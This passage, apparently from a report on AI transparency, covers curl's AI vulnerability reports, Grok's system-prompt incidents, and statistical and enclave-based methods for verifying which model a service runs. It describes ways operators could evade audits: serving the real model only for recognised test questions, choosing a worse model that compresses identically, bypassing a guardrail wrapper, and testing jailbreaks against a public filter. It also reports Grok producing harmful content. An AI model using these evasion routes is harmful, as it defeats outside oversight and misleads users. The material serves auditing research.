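Sharing merge rights also has risks. In XZ Utils, the attacker, Jia Tan, obtained them by doing helpful work. Requiring two independent people to approve every release could have made the attack harder, but XZ had few maintainers, and Jia Tan was one of them.

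The people who receive a finding may have no duty to respond to it. Stenberg points out in *ignore the slop* (2026) that open-source projects typically give no guarantees, so the law does not force them to fix flaws. He says curl fixes them anyway because its reputation depends on it, and because some of its developers have contracts to provide customers with secure releases. Someone who uploads a model as a hobby has neither reason to fix it.

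### AI reviewers and the curl project

Since 2025, AI tools have sharply increased the number of reviewers for some public code. The curl project, whose program transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations, has documented its experience in unusual detail. Until early 2026, the project paid bounties to people who reported vulnerabilities.

AI made it easy to write convincing but worthless vulnerability reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, dissects one that describes a crash in a function that doesn't exist. *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (ITPro, 2026) reports that the curl project received seven submissions in 16 hours in January 2026. The team had to investigate all seven to learn that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability.

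Stenberg had already tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped only a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January, hoping that people would stop sending in rubbish if it no longer paid.

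The rubbish largely stopped, but the reports that replaced it were harder to deal with. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April almost every report involved AI and most were good. Between 15% and 16% identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. The end of the bounty can't explain what happened in those projects, and in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* Stenberg mainly credits better tools.

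The code was now getting plenty of review, but too few people were available to deal with the findings. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. In October the project received about ten reports a day for a time, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. He says in his slides that assessing one report takes hours to days, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. Even if the average were only three hours, ten reports a day would take 30 hours of skilled work daily.

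In response, the team has handled reports of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, so anyone can comment or propose a fix. Only more serious reports stay private. The team also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, because many people were submitting AI-written changes they did not seem to understand. Elektroniktidningen quotes Willy Tarreau, who maintains the open-source program HAProxy, as writing that secrecy is pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since somebody else may publish the same flaw the next day.

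Anthropic, whose OSS Scanner service checks important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl a particularly large batch on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |
| **Total that Anthropic reported as vulnerabilities** | **45** |

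The scanner had found real problems in 41 of 45 cases, which is impressive for such a thoroughly examined program. It was much worse at judging their severity, partly because the curl project had recently adopted stricter criteria for calling something a vulnerability. The wrong finding recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the reported bugs had still not been fixed.

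AI reviewers are also less independent than you would expect from their number. Raymond's argument relies partly on different people noticing different things, but Stenberg lists among his problems duplicate reports from people running the same tools. A hundred reports from one model may cover little more than a single report would, and they may all miss the same flaw.

These tools could help outsiders review the public code of an AI system, such as a filter. Outsiders can also automate tests of a model's behaviour, which could produce thousands of questionable answers. Somebody would then have to decide which are faults. The curl team took hours or days to make that decision for each report, even with a written severity scale that it had used for years. Most AI developers have not published such a scale for what their models say.

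## How can anyone tell that what was published is what runs?

When the curl team fixes a flaw, users download a file and can check that it is the one the team released. People who use a chatbot on a company's website receive only its answers, and they have to infer from those whether the company is running the prompt, filter or model it published.

### Hashes and reproducible builds

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, calculated from its entire contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who downloads a model's weights can therefore calculate the hash and, if it matches the one the developer published, be confident that they have the developer's exact file.

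For ordinary software, people also want to know whether the program they run came from the source code that reviewers read. A tool called a compiler turns source code into the program that computers run, which people can hardly read. A dishonest developer could publish clean source code and ship a program compiled from something else. Reproducible builds make this easy to catch. The developer arranges the build so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a program identical to the shipped one, bit for bit. That takes some work, because build tools often write the time or a folder name into the program, and a single such difference changes the hash. If several strangers build the program and all get the published hash, the shipped program almost certainly came from the source they used. (They have to start from the public repository, because the script that inserted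 the XZ Utils backdoor was only in the release archive.)

Developers can't usually do the same for a model's weights. Training adds up many numbers on many chips at once, in an order that can vary from run to run. Because the chips round each result, the order affects the last digits, and these small differences grow as training continues. Even someone with all the code and data and enough money would probably get slightly different weights, and so a different hash. A hash can confirm that two people have the same model, but not that the published data produced it.

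Users of a hosted service have no file to hash, and the operator can announce the hash of the published file whatever it actually runs. (Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the code running on it, is meant to solve this problem.)

xAI's coding assistant Grok Build makes the difference concrete, because part of it runs on the customer's own computer. In July 2026 customers discovered that the tool could upload the entire folder they ran it in to xAI's storage. One reported seeing it upload SSH keys and a password database. xAI disabled the uploads, promised to delete the data and published the tool's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found that the uploading code was still there but seemed to be switched off. Customers who distrust xAI's version of the tool can compile their own from that source. They can't check the deletion,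 because the data were on xAI's servers, and none of the 844,530 published lines can confirm what happened there.

### Grok's system prompts

xAI has let people see more of its chatbot's system prompt than most companies do, and several incidents have tested how much that helps.

In February 2025 Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI did not try to keep Grok's system prompt secret, and users who read it found an instruction to ignore all such sources. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company withdrew it as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin also said he was glad that xAI kept the prompts open. The case supports him, since users read text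 from the live system, found the cause of the behaviour in it, and got xAI to remove it.

In May 2025 another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" unprompted in replies on X, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, records that xAI promised to update them regularly. The repository kept a history of changes, which a chatbot can't provide. But xAI's staff updated it by hand, and an employee who changes the live prompt without permission is unlikely to publish the change, so the repository offered little protection against another such incident.

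Two months later Grok produced antisemitic posts. xAI blamed a system prompt that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Readers of the repository couldn't tell whether xAI had run unpublished instructions or given an inaccurate explanation. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

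The repository did record some changes that month. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. xAI changed the prompts and published the new lines, including an instruction for Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Willison could link each problem to the sentence meant to fix it, but he still had to take xAI's word that the live system had received the same sentences.

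Asking the chatbot for its prompt, as people could in February, is not conclusive either. In July 2025 a customer reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, refused to reveal its prompt. Another user then got it to print what looked like a prompt. Willison pointed out that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching. Once a company has published a prompt, a model with web access can repeat it without having received it as an instruction.

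xAI seems to have stopped maintaining the repository. xAI's GitHub page in autumn 2025 gave 2 September as the date of the latest update and showed 46 unresolved problem reports and 25 proposed changes awaiting a decision. In November the Future of Life Institute still described xAI as releasing its prompts regularly. In January 2026 Grok was producing large numbers of sexualised images of women and children, and its public statements claimed that urgent fixes were under way. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that the published safety guidelines were then two months old. By the end of May, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the latest change was six months old, although the same page called the repository "actively updated". If xAI changed Grok's instructions because of the images, it didn't publish the change there in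 those months.

Other companies have published less or left parts out. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic publishes its prompts, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Anthropic's transparency industry-leading. But Willison reported in 2025 that the published version omitted the descriptions of the model's tools, which the model also reads before it answers.

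### The same text with different variables

Even if a company updated its repository every minute, the published text might not be what the model receives. xAI publishes Grok's prompts as templates with gaps that a program fills in for each request. A gap might hold the date or the user's location. Templates can also contain conditions, so that the program includes a paragraph only for some users.

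Suppose a template contains a paragraph on refusing requests for forged documents, and the program includes it only when a variable called "strict mode" is on. The operator can turn strict mode off for every user, and the repository will still be accurate. Or a template might have a gap for "additional instructions", where the operator can insert any text. Reviewers can see from the template that these variables exist, but they can't see the values, which are stored on the operator's servers.

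An operator could publish one value and use another, so publication alone wouldn't prove which values are in use. Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on what operators publish and test the systems' answers instead.

### Comparing a service with the published weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, many other companies offer to run the model for customers. These companies can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantization), and they may also retrain the model or set it up incorrectly. Customers see only the text the model produces, so they can't directly check for these changes.

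Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a statistical one. A tester runs the published weights on a trusted computer, sends the same prompts to the service, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. Two answers will usually differ even if the same model wrote both, so the test compares the whole collections. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates

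D = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service),

where A is the average number of matching positions in pairs drawn from the two sources named. This is a version of a standard measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If the service runs the published model faithfully, the three averages should be about equal, and D is close to zero. Suppose instead that two reference answers match in 10 places on average, two answers from the service in 14, and a mixed pair in 9. Then D = 10 + 14 − 18 = 6.

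Chance alone will make D differ slightly from zero. To find out how large a D is suspicious, the tester repeatedly draws both collections from the reference model and computes D each time. If the service's D is larger than 95% of those values, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the service matches the reference model, accepting a 5% risk of accusing a faithful service.

The power of such a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median power was 77% against changes such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). The test could also detect retraining. Gao and colleagues retrained a model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia passages had changed too, which suggests that testers don't need to guess exactly what an operator has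 altered.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one company's access point for one version of Meta's Llama. Nine companies ran these endpoints, and 11 of the 31 (35%) gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, including every Perplexity endpoint and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost at most a dollar. The services have changed since then, so the 35% describes only the endpoints as they were that summer. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, which was among the nine companies and whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in their paper and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

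Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. However, the test doesn't show why an endpoint differs or whether an altered model is less safe, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that any provider had swapped the model. If a reviewer has measured a 99% refusal rate on the downloaded weights, a failed test means only that customers of that endpoint shouldn't rely on that figure.

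### A developer tests its vendors

Developers of open models have noticed the same problem when others run their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, kept hearing from users whose benchmark results didn't match its own. Many of them had used the wrong settings for randomness. But Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports a "stark contrast" on one benchmark between the official service and an outside one, and says further tests found such differences were widespread. Moonshot concluded that the more openly it released its weights, the less control it had over quality.

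When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it also published the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests for companies that host its models. The first part checks that the service enforces the correct settings, and the rest measures performance on tasks chosen to reveal particular faults. For example, long mathematics problems expose memory errors and damage from quantization that short questions would miss. For comparison, Moonshot published the scores of its own service, including 98.4% on the mathematics problems. One complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so most customers will have to rely on the public leaderboard of vendors that Moonshot promised.

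The tests measure accuracy, so a vendor could remove every refusal from the model and still pass. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the published questions and use the full model only for those. The reference scores are assumed to be correct, but they come from Moonshot's own service, which competes with the vendors.

### When a provider swaps only some answers

A provider trying to save money undetected can answer most requests with the advertised model and a few with a cheaper one. No single answer reveals this. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to detect such partial substitution.

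The tester sends 200 ordinary requests to the service and keeps the answers. The tester then runs the published weights and has them calculate, for each token of each answer, the probability that the advertised model would have chosen it. An unlikely token has a high surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. An answer's score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where s is a token's surprisal, H is the surprisal one would expect on average at that point if the advertised model were writing, σ² is how much it would normally vary, and both sums run over all the tokens in the answer. Answers from the advertised model should score around zero, and an answer from another model often contains tokens that push the score up.

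Honest providers run the model at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random its choices are), usually without telling anyone, and this shifts the scores of all answers together. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on that count, the tester generates answers from the published weights under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and takes the strictest limit that keeps false alarms to 5% or less under each of them. In the main experiments the limits were between five and eight answers out of 200. If the provider swaps 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the cheaper model, and enough of those 20 must score above 3 to push the count over the limit.

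Mei and colleagues tried the test on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, served by independent companies. Among the 26 endpoints they classed as honest and ordinary, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% of audits. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and used a few minutes of GPU time. They then simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. The table shows the test's power when 10% of the answers came from the substitute model.

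| Advertised model | Substitute | Power with short answers | Power with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, hosted by an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.83 | 0.99 |
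| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test nearly always detects an unrelated model, but it can completely miss the previous release of the same model. In the worst case, doubling the number of requests to 400 and raising the share of swapped answers to 25% increased the chance of detection to only 7%. This matters for safety because developers often change a model's safety training between releases.

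Mei and colleagues also ran an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test on the short answers, and it caught none of the main substitutes at 10%. But Mei and colleagues developed the competing method, and Gao and colleagues built the older test to detect changes that affect all of a service's answers.

Mei and colleagues decided which endpoints to call "honest" from the providers' own descriptions and a short technical check, since they couldn't look inside the servers. They analysed ten other endpoints separately because these used heavily compressed weights, ignored the requested temperature or added their own system prompt. One provider disclosed that it added a system prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A company that adds safety instructions to an open model could appear to be cheating for the same reason.

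### How often a flag is right

Suppose a consumer group audits 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 (5%) secretly swap some answers. Suppose also that the test has a power of 1.00, so it flags all 50, and that every honest endpoint has the worst false-alarm rate that Mei and colleagues measured, 0.069. The test then also flags about 66 of the 950 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

50 / (50 + 950 × 0.069) ≈ 0.43.

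If the group published the names of all the endpoints it flagged, more than half would belong to honest companies. The test catches every dishonest endpoint and flags only 7% of honest ones, but honest endpoints outnumber dishonest ones 19 to 1.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. The false-positive rate of 0.069 came from one of nine Gemma endpoints in the long-answer experiment, and the average over those nine was about 0.009. At the average rate, the test would flag only about nine honest endpoints, and 85% of the flags would be correct.

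The group can also repeat the audit with new requests. If false alarms are due to chance, an honest endpoint that fails at a rate of 0.069 will fail twice in a row only about 0.5% of the time, and 92% of double flags would be right even under the harsh assumption. But repeating the audit doesn't help a provider that has added a harmless system prompt of its own, because its endpoint will fail nearly every time. The group would have to ask that provider what it had changed before accusing it.

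### Resold access to closed models

Both API-TAIL and the audit of the Llama endpoints by Gao and colleagues need published weights, so neither can show whether the official service for a closed model such as GPT-5 or Gemini runs the model its developer tested. Outsiders can still compare a reseller's service with the official one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where their answers come from. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 of these services and found that 187 research papers had relied on them. They audited three popular ones between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each, 24 endpoints in total.

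The study's main tool sends a fixed set of questions to an endpoint and finds the closest match in a database of known models' answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Seven of the 11 were advertised as closed models from OpenAI or Google, and the other four as DeepSeek models. One service sold "GPT-5" at the official price, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to supply the newer 2.5 Flash instead, and one of them charged about seven times the official price for it.

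In a controlled check with known models, the tool wrongly flagged endpoints that were running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of 24 such endpoints would fail by chance, so 11 failures are very unlikely to be accidents. However, the 3% comes from only three endpoints, and the tool may misidentify the substitute model. The two "GPT-5" endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse, so the services may have been running something that wasn't in the database.

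Passing an identity check didn't guarantee the right behaviour either. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning time to save money.

The differences affected safety results in both directions. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak called FlipAttack and rated how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. On one set of requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67, so a researcher who used a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was. With another jailbreak and set of requests, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 and the official one 0.01. Some published claims about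 the safety of closed models may therefore describe a system other than the one named in the paper.

### Comparing a closed service with its own past

Outsiders have no independent reference for the official service, but they can compare its current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues' test also works for this, with saved answers in place of the published weights. A reviewer could collect answers on the day a developer publishes a model card, repeat the same prompts every month, and test whether the answers have changed. If they have, the safety figures in the card may no longer apply.

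The monthly tests need a low false-alarm rate. At the usual 5% rate per test, a service that never changes has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of failing at least one of 12 tests. At 1%, the chance is about 11%. The reviewer should also include requests related to the safety claim. Retraining a model tends to change all its answers a little, but a new filter that acts only on requests for forged documents would not change how it continues Wikipedia passages.

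A detected change may be innocent, such as an announced new version, or even an improvement, such as a fix for a reported fault. The saved answers let the reviewer ask the developer to explain it. But the comparison can only detect changes made after the reviewer collected the first answers. If the service already differed from the system the developer had tested, every later test can pass even though the figures in the model card describe a different system.

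## Can hardware or cryptography tie a closed system to public code and public tests?

Comparing a service's answers can show that it has probably changed, but not which prompt, filter or model it is running. To prove what it is running, an operator needs evidence it could not have faked. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) listed verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems. Researchers have since built several prototypes, most of which depend on special hardware, and Apple runs a large service on the same principle.

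### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who controls the rest of the server sees only scrambled data.

Remote attestation lets people elsewhere check which program an enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

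1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, the computer hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application. Together these hashes are called the measurement.
3. The user sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and that number, so the operator can't pass off an old report as new. The report also contains an encryption key that exists only inside this enclave.
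4. The user checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published value. If they match, the user encrypts the request with the enclave's key, and only the measured program can read it.

An operator who changes one line of the program changes the measurement, and the user's device can then refuse to send anything.

A matching measurement alone doesn't reveal what the program does. To find out, people need the source code and a reproducible build, which lets them calculate the measurement themselves. Trask and colleagues point out that just one person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing a different value. However, the chip's firmware is closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it.

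### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to link a test result to a particular model, and then to link each of the model's answers to that result. They assume that the developer won't hand over its weights and that the auditor won't show its tests to the developer.

Their design begins with an optional preparation stage. The developer sends its encrypted model into an enclave, where a program compresses it because enclaves have limited memory. The enclave then signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions, which proves that the compressed model came from the original.

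For the audit, the developer loads the model into a fresh enclave and the auditor loads the tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result, with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.

To serve customers, the developer loads its model into another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

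If the tests are public, outsiders can hash them and confirm that the auditor used exactly those tests. If the tests are secret, the hash shows only whether two models were given the same test, and outsiders have to trust the auditor that the test was good. Reviewers can't check the grading either, because the enclave releases no transcripts.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, which they compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with the uncompressed model on a GPU:

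| | Compressed model, in an enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of GPU inference. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). Most of the difference is because Amazon's enclaves can't use GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU version could reduce the overhead to about five times.

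Even the prototype would be usable for an audit. Suppose an auditor runs 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's hidden set, and each answer is 300 tokens long. One enclave would take about 23 days to generate the answers, compared with five hours on the GPU, but it would cost only about $209. A chatbot's customers, however, would wait nearly three minutes for each answer.

The preparation stage is weak because its signed statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the full model. Schnabl and colleagues say the stage allows a developer to serve the full model while convincing others that the audit of the compressed one is "a valid approximation". In the prototype, the two models' scores on MMLU differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of a different context size. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but the compressed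 model scored 1.7%, 2.0% and 2.4% on different machines because of random variation in its output. With 500 prompts, the true rates of the two models could easily differ by a percentage point.

Compression could also let a dishonest developer cheat. Rounding discards information, so many different full models compress to exactly the same model, and all of them would get the same audit result. The developer could look for one of these that behaves worse. If a safety claim has little margin for error, the auditor should therefore run at least some of the tests on the full model. Alternatively, the developer can serve the compressed model, so customers get exactly what the auditor tested.

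### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has a smaller aim, which is to let a developer prove that an answer passed through a particular open-source filter while keeping the rest of the AI agent secret.

The filter is part of a public program, the wrapper, which starts inside an enclave. After the chip has measured the wrapper, the developer loads the secret agent into it, and from then on everything the agent receives or produces goes through the wrapper. For each answer, the enclave signs

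(m, Hash(x, r)),

where m is the wrapper's measurement, x is the user's request and r is the answer. The user calculates m from the public source code and hashes the request and answer. If the developer has altered the filter, m will be wrong, and if it has altered the answer afterwards, the hash will be wrong. Jin and colleagues simulated 210 attempts to tamper with the filter, the answer or the signed statement, and the check caught all of them.

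In their tests, the enclave slowed the filters and the agent by 25% to 38%, and each signature added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

Suppose a hosted service used the filter from the earlier example, which blocks 60% of test requests for forged documents. If each answer came with such a proof, outsiders would know that the service runs this filter and therefore blocks at least 60% of those test requests.

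Jin and colleagues nonetheless warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety. In their experiments, Llama Guard 3, an open filter model from Meta, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test ways around it until harmful answers get through.

The measurement also leaves out anything the developer loads later, so the developer can replace the agent at any time without changing m. If the agent can execute commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to written instructions. The developer can also change settings without changing m if the wrapper reads them from a separate file, unless the wrapper's programmers include them in what the enclave signs.

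In the prototype, the models ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent requests over the internet to GPT-5.1 and to a commercial service that hosts Llama Guard. A valid proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from this service, but not that the service ran the genuine Llama Guard. More than a third of the hosted Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024 did not match Meta's weights.

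### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When an iPhone or Mac can't handle an AI request by itself, such as summarising an email, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple promises that PCC uses the data only to answer the request, deletes it afterwards and never lets Apple's staff see it.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explains how outsiders can check what software its servers run. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log and publishes the software itself within 90 days. Users' devices automatically check each server's measurement and refuse to send data if it isn't in the log. To run a version that kept people's data, Apple would have to put it in the log, where researchers would notice it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published in October 2024, announced the release of tools for running the server software on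 a Mac and the source code of some key components. It also offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher at the security company used Apple's tools to find a flaw in the software that sets up PCC servers. The flaw compromised the service's privacy guarantees, and the researcher received $150,000.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the service without Apple's help and found that it didn't quite match its description. The published source code checks the signature on a token that proves a device may use the service, but the servers accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The servers may have been running the published software with the signature check switched off. They also accepted some "one-time" tokens up to five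 times. Strangers still couldn't get in this way, because each request needs another valid token too. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's builds aren't reproducible, so researchers can link a server to a published program but can't confirm that the program came from the published source code.

The same study found that PCC's replies didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple deleting the data, but a server that stored requests without using them would pass the same test.

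Attestation suits PCC because Apple's main claim is about what the software does with data, which people can investigate by studying the software. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't directly establish its properties, such as never training on users' images. Somebody has to examine the program to establish those.

Checking a claim about the model's answers, such as that it rarely gives dangerous medical advice, requires testing the model as well as studying the software, and Apple makes such tests difficult. Its research tools run demonstration models, and PCC has no public interface for sending arbitrary questions. Dittmar and colleagues had to disable security protections on a Mac to send their own, and were limited to about 1,000 requests per device token per day. The model scored noticeably below Apple's published figure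 on the MMLU benchmark when they used Apple's 2024 method. The researchers suspect differences in configuration explain much of the gap.

Apple also pays for independent audits of PCC every quarter. The audits cover how Apple sets up and protects the servers, but Apple states that the auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

### Closed models in GPU enclaves

By 2026 enclaves could include GPUs, which made attestation practical for larger models. In June Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some PCC requests would run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple says that components that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* objects that users now have to trust more companies and their supply chains. Both can be true, since an attacker would have to defeat two vendors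 to forge an attestation, but a flaw in one vendor's component might still leak data. The full set of protections was to arrive gradually over the summer, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026).

Trask and colleagues piloted a safety evaluation in a GPU enclave. MLCommons keeps some of AILuminate's prompts secret, and sending them to Gemini through Google's ordinary interface would reveal them to Google. Google instead loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, into the enclave, which used an Nvidia H100. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, loaded encrypted AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private prompts. A similar trial in 2024, with the UK's institute and Anthropic, had used only GPT-2, a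 model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

The design requires each side to approve the other's code before it runs. A developer can black out part of its code, and the software then checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The pilot didn't fully meet this standard, as the paper acknowledges. Gemini's code relies on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders can't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google developed the model, operated the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

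The paper, many of whose authors work for Google, gives no scores. It also doesn't link the tested weights to the service that Google's customers use. To do that, Google would have to run the public service in enclaves too, as in the serving stage of Attestable Audits. Computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% overhead, which they didn't measure themselves, and say that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

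### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation is reliable only if the keys inside the chips stay secret. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat, and that users may reasonably think this unlikely.

But people have also broken enclaves without the chip maker's help. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced another, called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the memory traffic of servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. They obtained attestation keys from Intel machines that let them forge attestations, and showed that the keys also undermined Nvidia's GPU enclaves.

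TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so it is little use to a remote hacker. But the developer or the company hosting its model can open its own servers, and outsiders checking a safety claim need protection against those companies. Apple tries to limit this risk for PCC by photographing server components at high resolution during manufacture and having an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre.

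Chip makers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and users can reject attestations from older versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But this puts the secret weights and tests in several enclaves, and an attacker needs to break only one of them to steal both.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights or requiring users to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, the commitment keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from swapping them later.

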